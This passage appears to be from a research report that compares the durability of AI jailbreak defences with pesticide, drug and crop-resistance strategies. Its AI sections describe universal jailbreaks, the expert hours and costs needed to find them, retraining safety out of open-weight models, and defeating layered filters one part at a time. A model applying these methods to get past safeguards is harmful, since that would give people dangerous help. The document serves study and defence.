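The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, when Jain and colleagues had to stop to limit computing costs. Counting only the first attempt would have made all three models look almost unbreakable.

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, which is close to Gemini's result. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those that couldn't won none of 36.

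Memory helped defenders too. In another set of contests, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier attempts. A real attacker can often remove that advantage by opening a new conversation.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the right answer to each attack. In the version by Madry and colleagues, a program computes new attacks against the current model at every training step, so the model can't memorise a fixed set.

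Madry and colleagues tested their method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, letting an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their model correctly classified about 87% of unaltered images and about 47% of attacked ones. In 2020, Croce and Hein used stronger attacks and lowered its accuracy on attacked images to 44%. That three-point drop was small for this field, where the accuracy of other defences had fallen to almost zero. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% on the same kind of test. They projected that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling, and that getting close to that would be impractical.

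Adversarial training gives partial protection. Nasr and colleagues write that it works only against the kind of attack used in training. A model trained to withstand small changes in colour may still fail on a rotated image. This is a greater problem for language models, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a forbidden request.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack up to a certain size can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee in 2019 for randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

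Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer cannot change if an attacker moves the image by less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This is the one-sided form, which treats all the other answers as a single rival with probability 1 − p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

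The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves every noisy copy by the same distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this lowers the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability starts at 99% and is still at least 63% after a move of 1, so the original answer remains the most common. At 1.16 it could fall to 50%, and beyond that another answer might become more common. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

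In practice, developers estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong, and developers can set that chance in advance.

New attacks can't weaken this guarantee, because the proof covers every possible change within the radius. But the radius is small. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard test image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.003 in each, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Turning a single white pixel black changes the image by a distance of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

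The guarantee covers only the stated threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed to make. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign usually changes the image by much more than 1.16, and the proof then no longer applies, though the model may still answer correctly. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so an image the model misclassifies can have one too.

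Jailbreaks are hard to rule out with a proof that covers only small changes to an input. Two requests for the same forbidden instructions may have no words in common, so a guarantee for small changes to one does not cover the other.

### How much effort does an attack take?

The best figures for how much effort it takes to break the defences of current language models come from professional testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined.

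The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied greatly. An expert took ten minutes to get information about biological weapons from one model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting it from another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. The comparison involves only two systems, so it doesn't show that all models improved. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a similar gap between topics, with five hours needed for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much work developers put into their safeguards, and more capable models were hardly more robust.

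Even in 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In February of that year, the institute had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, and hours of expert work are a poor measure of protection once software can do part of that work.

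#### Two rounds of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has invited outsiders to attack filters that check what goes into and comes out of its Claude models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. They could win up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

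Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, which it says it would not do in normal use.

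Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that costs far less to run and refuses fewer harmless requests. By publication, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and had found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

Those 1,700 hours are weak evidence that the new system is stronger. At the public test's average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time, even if the new system were no stronger than the old one. By the same calculation, they would have found none in the prototype's 3,000 hours 44% of the time. These estimates assume equally skilled testers and similar rules, which is doubtful. Anthropic has other evidence of progress, including a test in which a redesigned filter more than halved the number of successful attacks.

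Pooled hours also say little about how long one good attacker would need. In the public test, the average participant spent about 11 hours.

#### The price of a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured effort in money. They collected 67 known elements of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. In July 2026, they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of these elements and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

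| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 guided by experts | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit on the cost to an attacker who uses this method. A different method could cost much less. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so theirs is a large static test. Expertise still mattered a great deal, raising the share of universal combinations for Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%.

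Newer models were not always harder to break. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four areas.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result in Timm and colleagues' tests, but adaptive testers did find jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company had also searched for them with intensive automated testing. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that testers reported, so the version that Timm and colleagues tested may have been more resistant than those the institute tested. But the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

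In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also tested Astra against older jailbreaks and new automated attacks. Neither document says how many hours an outside expert would need to jailbreak Astra, so it is unclear whether the improvement means much more work for an attacker.

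### Safeguards that anyone can retrain

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and change it. An attacker can then switch off any separate filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that these open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

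When attackers can retrain a model, a useful measure of the effort needed to defeat a safeguard is how much retraining it survives. Ordinary safety training survives very little. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. Other researchers then designed safeguards to withstand retraining, but a 2024 study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes in the retraining could defeat some of them.

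Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological weapons. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request.

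### Malware classifiers over time

Malware classifiers try to tell harmful software from harmless software. Researchers can estimate how long one stays accurate by training it on programs from one year and testing it on programs from the following months.

In 2023, Chen, Ding and Wagner tested an Android malware classifier on apps newer than those it was trained on. Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most malware and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. In 2025, Haque and colleagues published a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and standard classifiers still got worse on later apps.

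Earlier studies had often missed the decline because they mixed apps from different years at random before dividing them into training and test sets. Pendlebury and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this let a classifier learn from apps newer than those it was tested on.

This decline is mostly erosion, since the later programs did not exist when the classifier was new. Attackers responding to the classifier did not cause all of it, because malware writers also change their programs to exploit new phone features, and harmless apps change too. The six-month loss is therefore an upper estimate of the loss from deliberate evasion.

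### Human attackers and evolving organisms

The attackers in Jain and colleagues' comparison won only when they could see their earlier failures, whereas a bacterium killed by an antibiotic passes nothing on. People can also plan three changes that work only in combination and make them all at once, but a mutation that helps a pathogen only alongside two others will rarely spread by itself. The small chance that several mutations arise together helps explain why vaccines last, but it can't be used to estimate how often people will get past a defence with several parts.

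Attackers also copy each other's methods. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work less well, because developers block them, but the underlying ideas often work again in a new form.

Something like cross-resistance does exist. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally defeated but only 12% of the time on the other two models. How well the attacks transferred depended on which model they had first defeated. Attacks that had defeated GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had defeated Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

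Crop breeders would take this as an argument for variety, since a strain that overcomes one resistance gene may fail in the next field. The argument is weaker for AI models, because a fungus harms only the fields it can infect, while someone who wants dangerous instructions needs just one capable model that will give them and can switch to a less well defended model if a jailbreak fails.

Refuges would not work for AI models, because jailbreaks don't spread by interbreeding. Leaving a model unprotected would not reduce what attackers know about jailbreaks, and it would give them an easy alternative to the protected models.

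Some jailbreaks have a drawback similar to the fitness cost of biological resistance. Anthropic found that some made Claude worse at answering difficult science questions, with scores as low as 32% compared with 74% normally. This resembles incomplete resistance to Bt crops. But the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Even a jailbreak that makes answers worse won't become rarer when nobody needs it, because people can keep it in a file.

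The size and variety of the attacking population matter in both machine learning and crop disease. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model, though in three times as many contests. A defence tested by one team may therefore have many weaknesses that another team would find, much as a resistance gene can look durable until farmers plant it in a region where the fungus is more varied.

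Defenders of AI systems can change a defence in days, an advantage that growers lack. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted that task. The attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios but stayed the same in another, where the attacker was after a password. Quick fixes can thus be effective but narrow, and they depend on someone reporting the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the UK AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

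An AI developer can train a model on the prompts in a published static test, or on similar ones. The score will then improve even if the model is no better at stopping unpublished attacks. The diagnostic dose that entomologists use is also known beforehand, but an insecticide maker gains little from knowing it, because the test uses insects from the field and the chemical either kills them or doesn't.

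## Do several countermeasures together outlast one at a time?

A defender with two countermeasures can use both at once or hold one back until the other fails. Using both at once has often lasted longer, but some combinations have added very little. The main strategies differ in whether an individual pest or pathogen has to survive both.

| Strategy | What people do | Does each target face both at once? |
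|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | Put two resistance genes or toxins in every plant | Yes |
| Chemical mixture | Apply two pesticides together | Yes |
| Variety mixture | Sow two varieties, each with one gene, in the same field | No |
| Mosaic | Use different countermeasures in different fields | No |
| Rotation | Alternate between countermeasures on a schedule | No |
| Sequential use | Use one until it fails, then switch to the other | No |

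The word "mixture" is confusing because it covers two different strategies. A mixture of two pesticides works like a pyramid, because both chemicals reach the same insect or weed, but a mixture of two crop varieties works like a mosaic with tiny fields, because each plant has only one of the two resistance genes. Bourguet groups the strategies this way. Combination therapy in medicine, bed nets with two ingredients, and vaccines that provoke antibodies against many sites also work like pyramids.

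### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose one target in a million resists toxin A, one in a million resists toxin B, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently. In a population of a billion, either toxin alone would leave about 1,000 resistant survivors to breed. One target in a trillion should resist both, so using the toxins together would leave a survivor in only about one such population in a thousand.

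This gain disappears if some targets already resist both toxins, even if they are very rare. By the formula in the first section, with 90% exposure and a 99% kill, half the population resists a toxin after about 6 generations, so using A and then B lasts about 12. If doubly resistant targets already exist at one in a trillion, they also need about 12 generations to make up half of a population treated with both toxins. In an enormous population, then, the combination may last no longer than the two toxins used in sequence.

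Cross-resistance can also remove the gain. If one target in 100 million has a single change that defeats both toxins, a billion targets include ten with that change, 10,000 times as many as would resist both if resistance to each toxin were independent. If the whole population already resists A, the combination is no better than B alone, and about 1,000 targets survive.

Less obviously, a weak partner makes resistance to A more useful to the target. A target that resists only A still has to survive B, so its resistance helps little if B kills nearly everything. Suppose a share c of the targets encounters both toxins and the rest encounter neither, and each toxin kills a share k of the susceptible targets it reaches. Fully susceptible targets survive at a rate of 1 − c + c(1 − k)², and those that resist only A survive at a rate of 1 − ck. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the multiplier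 for the odds of resistance to A. The table assumes 90% exposure, no fitness cost and no doubly resistant targets.

| Share killed by each toxin | Multiplier with A alone | Multiplier with A and B | Generations to half resistant, A alone | The same, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7 | about 23 | about 26 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.7 | about 8 | about 25 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 1.09 | about 6 | about 160 |

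When toxins A and B each kill only half of the susceptible targets, adding B hardly slows resistance to A. When each kills 99%, adding B slows it about 26-fold. Combinations need refuges too, because most of this benefit comes from the 10% of targets that neither toxin reaches. If both toxins reached every target, B would kill the same share of the A-resistant targets as of the susceptible ones, and resistance to A would spread as fast as it would without B.

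### Tuberculosis and HIV

Doctors learned about combining drugs soon after they got streptomycin, their first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) cites counts that Marjorie Pyle made from patients' sputum. In one patient, the share of resistant bacteria rose from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 after five weeks of treatment.

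Britain's Medical Research Council then tested streptomycin together with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic drug. It published the results in November 1950 as *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid*, and followed them with a trial of different PAS doses.

| Treatment | Cases with streptomycin resistance | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Streptomycin alone | 70% | 120 days |
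| Streptomycin and PAS | at most 9% | 120 days |
| Streptomycin and 5 g of PAS a day | 41% | 5 months |
| Streptomycin and 20 g of PAS a day | 7% | 5 months |

The smaller dose of PAS was enough to treat the disease, but it protected streptomycin much less. A doctor who judged the doses only by how patients felt could easily have chosen the smaller one.

Two drugs were barely enough for the worst cases. Kerantzas and Jacobs put spontaneous resistance to streptomycin at about 1 in 100,000 bacteria, and the number of bacteria in severe tuberculosis at 100 million to 10 billion. If resistance to PAS were equally common and independent, one bacterium in 10 billion would resist both drugs, so the most heavily infected patients might have one before treatment began. With a third such drug, only one in a million billion would resist all three.

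That third drug was isoniazid. Used alone, it led to resistance in 70% of cases after three months. Together with streptomycin and PAS, it cured most patients, with relapse rates as low as 4% in some groups treated for one to two years. Between 1% and 3% of patients arrived with bacteria already resistant to any given drug, and adding a third drug left them with two that worked.

The arithmetic holds only if all the drugs are present all the time. If a patient stops taking one, the bacteria can adapt to the others separately, which is one reason health workers began watching patients take their pills.

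Doctors have usually treated HIV with three drugs since the second half of the 1990s. They choose the drugs so that a mutation against one does not protect the virus from the other two, according to *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*. *Lopinavir plus nucleoside reverse-transcriptase inhibitors, lopinavir plus raltegravir, or lopinavir monotherapy* reports results from EARNEST, a randomised trial that compared lopinavir alone with two combinations in patients whose first treatment had failed. After 144 weeks, 11% of patients who took lopinavir alone had a virus with mutations against its class of drugs, compared with 4% of those who also took raltegravir and 2% of those who also took drugs from an older class, the NRTIs. The difference between the two combinations could have been due to chance.

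The success of the NRTIs is surprising because many patients' viruses already seemed resistant to them. Paton and colleagues reported in *The Lancet HIV* in 2017 that patients whose resistance tests predicted no benefit from any of their NRTIs did at least as well as the others. A drug can evidently still help when the virus is partly resistant to it, perhaps because resistance mutations weaken the virus.

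HIV can also become resistant to three drugs without acquiring three mutations at once. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* describes resistance that evolved against one drug after another, sometimes after five or more years of treatment. It models drugs whose strength varies over time and between parts of the body. Where only one drug is present, the virus can grow with a mutation against that drug alone, and its descendants then need one fewer mutation to resist all three.

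### Two-toxin cotton in Australia and the United States

Tabashnik contrasts how cotton growers in the two countries moved from plants with one Bt toxin, Cry1Ac, to plants with both Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pests | Two species of *Helicoverpa* | Corn earworm, also a *Helicoverpa* |
| One-toxin cotton | 1996–2003 | 1996–2010 |
| Refuge with one-toxin cotton | 70% | At least 4% |
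| Resistance to Cry1Ac before the change | No | Yes, by 2002 |
| Two-toxin cotton | 2004–2015 | From 2003 |
| Overlap between the two | None | 8 years |
| Result | Still susceptible to both | Resistant to both |

Pests evolve resistance to two-toxin cotton more easily when farmers grow one-toxin cotton at the same time. An insect that resists Cry1Ac survives and breeds on one-toxin cotton. When its offspring feed on two-toxin cotton, only Cry2Ab can kill them. In the United States, many earworms already resisted Cry1Ac when two-toxin cotton arrived.

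It is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the overlap. Australia also had far larger refuges, and its pests were different species that were susceptible at the start. American earworms feed on Bt corn too, which makes related toxins. Cry1Ac had the same weakness in both countries, though, since it did not reach a high dose against these pests.

In a greenhouse experiment, Zhao and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2005) tested how growing one-toxin and two-toxin Bt broccoli together affects resistance in diamondback moths. After 26 generations, moths kept with both kinds of plant could survive on either. Few or none of those kept with only two-toxin plants could. The moths carried resistance genes from the beginning, so the experiment shows how growing the two kinds together speeds the spread of those genes, but it doesn't measure how long a crop would last in the field.

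In 2016, Australian growers planted 92% of their cotton with a variety that added a third toxin, Vip3Aa, while their pests were still susceptible to all three. American growers could also buy cotton with three toxins, but against many earworm populations only Vip3Aa still worked. Tabashnik calls this a "1-toxin product", and the earworm shows early signs of resistance to Vip3Aa.

### Rootworm corn with RNA interference

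Seed companies added a new kind of countermeasure against the corn rootworm after older ones had already weakened. Rootworms are beetles whose larvae eat corn roots, and they cost American farmers $2 billion a year in lost yield. The new trait, DvSnf7, was added to corn that already made Bt proteins. It makes the plant produce RNA that switches off a gene the rootworm needs, a method called RNA interference. Because this works quite differently from a Bt toxin, cross-resistance seemed unlikely.

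In September 2025, Tabashnik and Carrière analysed 998 measurements from 12 field studies covering 2005 to 2023. They found no sign of strong cross-resistance between DvSnf7 and the Bt proteins. Even so, rootworms resistant to the Bt proteins did more damage to the roots of the combined corn, and more of them survived to adulthood.

The likely reason is that DvSnf7 is too weak to protect roots on its own. It was much less effective at preventing root injury than at reducing the number of adult beetles that emerged. RNA interference kills slowly, which gives larvae time to feed. Combining two independent countermeasures therefore isn't enough if one has lost much of its effect and the other doesn't prevent the damage. Tabashnik and Carrière recommend combining traits that are each highly effective, planting more corn without them, and rotating corn with other crops.

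### Simulations of crop genes

A weak partner also does little in simulations. In their earlier rust simulation, Rimbaud and colleagues found that adding a second gene for complete resistance delayed the fungus's establishment from under one year to about 21. When the partner instead gave partial resistance that halved the fungus's infection rate, spore production or another trait, the main gene failed almost as quickly as it did alone. When the partial resistance was 90% effective, the main gene lasted 11 to 31 years on average, depending on the trait.

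Field experiments suggest that weaker partial resistance can sometimes help more than this. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* (Pilet-Nayel, Moury and colleagues, 2017) describes one with *Rlm6*, an oilseed rape gene against stem canker. Under repeated selection, the fungus took three years to overcome *Rlm6* in otherwise susceptible plants but eight years in partly resistant ones. In peppers, partial resistance protected a major gene against potato virus Y in several ways, including slowing the virus's growth and increasing the number of mutations it needed to overcome the gene. The rust simulation did not include such effects.

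*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model to compare four ways of deploying two complete resistance genes. Its 180,000 simulations each covered 48 years and varied in field layout, mutation rate and fitness cost.

Pyramids usually lasted longest. At a low mutation rate (one in 10 million spores), the fungus never overcame one, while the other strategies often lost at least one gene. At a high rate (one in 10,000), mosaics, variety mixtures and rotations nearly always lost both genes within a season, while pyramids lasted all 48 years in 30% of the runs.

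The ranking changed when Rimbaud and colleagues counted how often a strain able to overcome both genes became established. At the high mutation rate, with a 75% fitness cost for each mutation, this happened in 49% of runs with pyramids and 41% with rotations, but only 11% with mosaics and 9% with variety mixtures. Each mutation carries its fitness cost only on plants that lack the gene it overcomes, so the strain avoids both costs only on plants with both genes, which only the pyramid provides. Without fitness costs, the strain emerged in almost every run at this mutation rate.

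Rotation had an advantage after both genes had failed. A strain adapted to one variety lost its host when farmers switched to the other, and many such strains died out. The benefit would probably be smaller on real farms, because in the model every resistant field changed variety at the same time. Real neighbours follow different schedules, so spores can blow to a field where the old variety is still growing.

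Some of the simulation's assumptions also favoured pyramids. The fungus did not reproduce sexually, its mutations were independent, and no virulent strains existed at the start. In practice, breeders often build a pyramid by adding a new gene to ones that farmers have already used for years, so the fungus may need only one more mutation to overcome it.

Few experiments test these models. Bourguet describes a three-year comparison in which two kinds of resistance to root-knot nematodes, tiny worms that attack roots, lasted longer in a pyramid than in variety mixtures or rotations. In a 24-generation greenhouse experiment published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2003, Zhao and colleagues found that diamondback moths adapted more slowly to two-toxin broccoli than to one-toxin plants in a mosaic. Some European wheat varieties have resisted yellow rust for more than 15 years, and breeders later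 found that they carried combinations of genes. That evidence is weaker because the researchers chose varieties whose resistance had already lasted.

### Mixtures and rotations of pesticides

The best field evidence on herbicides comes from a study of waterhemp on 105 Illinois grain farms, which Evans and colleagues published in *Pest Management Science* in 2016. They compared the weed's resistance to glyphosate with over 500 yearly spraying records. Fields where farmers used herbicides with an average of 2.5 sites of action at a time were 83 times less likely to produce resistant waterhemp than fields with an average of 1.5. Resistance was more common where farmers changed herbicides more from year to year.

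That result supports mixtures over rotations, but the farmers chose their own herbicides. Those who mixed products may therefore also have controlled weeds better in other ways, and some may have changed products because resistance had already appeared. Evans and colleagues thought mixing would delay resistance without preventing it.

Van den Bosch and colleagues reviewed experiments and models of fungicide mixtures in a 2014 paper in *Phytopathology*. They found that adding a second fungicide slowed selection for resistance to the first, even when the second had a single target, and that a more effective partner slowed it more. They found few studies on how much longer a fungicide lasts in a mixture, and few on resistance that depends on many genes. Rotating fungicides has given less consistent results. In the laboratory experiment by Ballu and colleagues, alternation sometimes had no effect.

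South and Hastings modelled insecticides against mosquitoes in *Malaria Journal* in 2018. In their model, resistance to an insecticide always evolved more slowly in a mixture than when that insecticide was used alone. But a mixture uses both insecticides at once, so the fair comparison is with using one and then the other, which sometimes lasted longer. Mixtures did best when each insecticide killed nearly all the susceptible mosquitoes, as in the table of multipliers above.

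Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from what they compare. Almost any combination makes its first component last longer than it would alone, but only some make the whole supply last longer than sequential use would. Results also depend on dose, because a grower who mixes two products at half strength to save money may turn two strong countermeasures into two weak ones. Bourguet cites an overall ranking for pesticides that puts combinations first, rotations and mosaics tied for second, and sequential use last. The ranking applies only to full doses of products with different modes of action, before resistance has evolved.

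### Does combining select for resistance to everything?

Critics object that mixtures favour targets that can survive every component. A 2020 study of black-grass, a weed, in England gives this some support. In *Nature Communications*, Comont and colleagues compared the weed's resistance across the country with farmers' spraying records. Where farmers had used more mixtures, black-grass had less of the specialised resistance that alters the site where one herbicide acts, but more of a general kind, in which the plant breaks down many herbicides faster.

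General resistance is especially troublesome because it can protect a weed from products it has never been exposed to. One set of changes can let a plant break down two herbicides even if they have different targets, and the independence calculation doesn't account for this. Before relying on a mixture, scientists would have to check for shared routes of breakdown as well as shared targets.

Combining countermeasures can also make a failure more expensive, because a grower who uses two products together may lose both and have none in reserve. Bourguet defines the risk as the probability of breakdown multiplied by its economic impact. If a combination halves the chance of failure in a given decade but triples the cost of a failure, the expected loss rises by half. This objection to combining countermeasures is strongest when no replacement is available.

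Extra resistance genes may have drawbacks even while they work. Horgan, Almazan and colleagues bred rice with up to three regions of DNA that protect against leafhoppers (*Unanticipated benefits and potential ecological costs associated with pyramiding leafhopper resistance loci*, 2019). Without pests, plants with more of these regions grew less and produced less grain, but yields did not differ significantly under ordinary field conditions.

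### Layered safeguards on AI models

AI developers also combine defences, such as refusal training and separate filters on requests and answers. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

Filters that one company trains on similar data may well share blind spots, and an attacker can search for them. The 1% applies to attacks drawn at random from a collection, but an attacker who finds an attack that passes both filters can use it every time.

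Attackers can beat the two filters one at a time if they can tell which one blocked a request. Suppose one wording in ten gets past each filter. An attacker who tries complete attacks at random needs 100 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who knows which filter blocked each request can find a way past one in about 10 attempts, then keep that part fixed and spend about 10 more on the other. With five filters, the first attacker needs 100,000 attempts on average and the second about 50. This assumes that the solution for one filter still works while the attacker changes the rest.

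In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues tested an attack that beats layered safeguards one part at a time. They put filters before and after a language model, and ordinary attacks seeking highly dangerous information succeeded 0% of the time. When they found a way past each part and combined these methods, the success rate was 71%. Attacks developed entirely on a different set of safeguards still succeeded 33% of the time. Developers can make this kind of attack harder by hiding which filter blocked a request.

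Layered defenses can still block a large share of attacks. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its first Constitutional Classifiers, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unprotected model, compared with 4.4% against the protected one. The test was static, so it measured how much the filters added against known kinds of attack. Testers who adapt their attacks have still found universal jailbreaks in newer models with several layers, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

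How developers connect the filters also affects how many attacks get through. If either filter can block a request, an attack has to get past both, but each filter adds its own wrongful refusals. Anthropic's newer system, published in 2026, uses a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute to decide which conversations a stronger classifier should examine. An attack on this system succeeds if it gets past either stage. If two independent stages each missed 10% of attacks, 19% would get through, compared with 1% if either stage could block on its own, so the first stage needs a very low threshold for flagging.

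### When layering has worked

Tabashnik's ideal conditions for a two-toxin crop are no cross-resistance in the pest, toxins that each kill nearly all susceptible insects, rare and recessive resistance, no one-toxin plants growing alongside, and plentiful refuges. Few real combinations meet all these conditions, but some have still worked. Australian cotton lasted even though Cry1Ac, one of its toxins, fell short of a high dose, and the NRTIs helped HIV patients whose viruses already seemed resistant to them.

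The most consistent requirement is that a countermeasure be combined with another that can control the target by itself. Streptomycin needed the full dose of PAS, and rootworm corn did poorly because DvSnf7 could not protect the roots once the Bt proteins had become less effective. The cotton and broccoli results suggest that it also helps to introduce the components together while the target is still susceptible to each. AI developers can choose a strong second safeguard, but they can't ensure that the safeguards fail independently, because the attacker chooses what to send.

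A working combination can also hide the loss of one component. If toxin A stops working while toxin B still kills 99% of the pests, farmers will see good control and have no reason to suspect that A has failed. Only testing each toxin separately would reveal the failure.

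## Can monitoring detect the loss early enough to act?

Monitoring helps only if it finds resistance while it is rare and leaves time to respond. If a share p of the population is resistant, the number of individuals that testers need for a 95% chance of finding at least one resistant individual is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 individuals when 1% are resistant and 2,995 when 0.1% are. The table also shows how long it would then take for half the population to become resistant, using the odds calculation from the first section. A ninefold rise in each generation corresponds to heavy use of an effective countermeasure, and a doubling corresponds to use on about half the population.

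| Resistant share | Individuals to test | Generations to half resistant, odds rising ninefold | The same, odds doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 299 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.1 | 10.0 |

Testing ten times as many individuals detects resistance about one generation earlier if it is spreading fast, and just over three generations earlier if it is spreading slowly. An insect population that breeds four times a season could go from 1% resistant to 50% resistant before the season ends.

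Some of that time passes before testers have a result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sometimes had to breed Asian corn borers from China in the laboratory for one or more generations to get enough caterpillars to test (*Seven Years of Monitoring Susceptibility to Cry1Ab and Cry1F*).

The formula also assumes a random sample and a test that never gives a false negative. Three hundred caterpillars from a few egg masses are mostly siblings, so they provide much less information about a district than 300 unrelated ones.

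### Missed resistance in the corn earworm

The US Environmental Protection Agency requires companies that sell Bt crops to monitor pests for resistance. For caterpillar pests, the companies collect larvae from ordinary plants, feed them a diet containing a diagnostic dose of the toxin, and investigate unexpected damage in Bt fields. In 2021, *Sweet Corn Sentinel Monitoring for Lepidopteran Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Toxins* reported that this programme had found no significant change in the corn earworm. By then the insect had evolved practical resistance.

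The same paper describes a more direct test, a network of 73 trials in 16 US states and four Canadian provinces. Collaborators planted Bt sweet corn beside a nearly identical variety without the toxin and counted the earworm larvae in the ears. They divided the number of larvae per Bt ear by the number per ordinary ear. This survival ratio is 0 if the toxin kills every larva and 1 if equal numbers survive on both kinds of corn.

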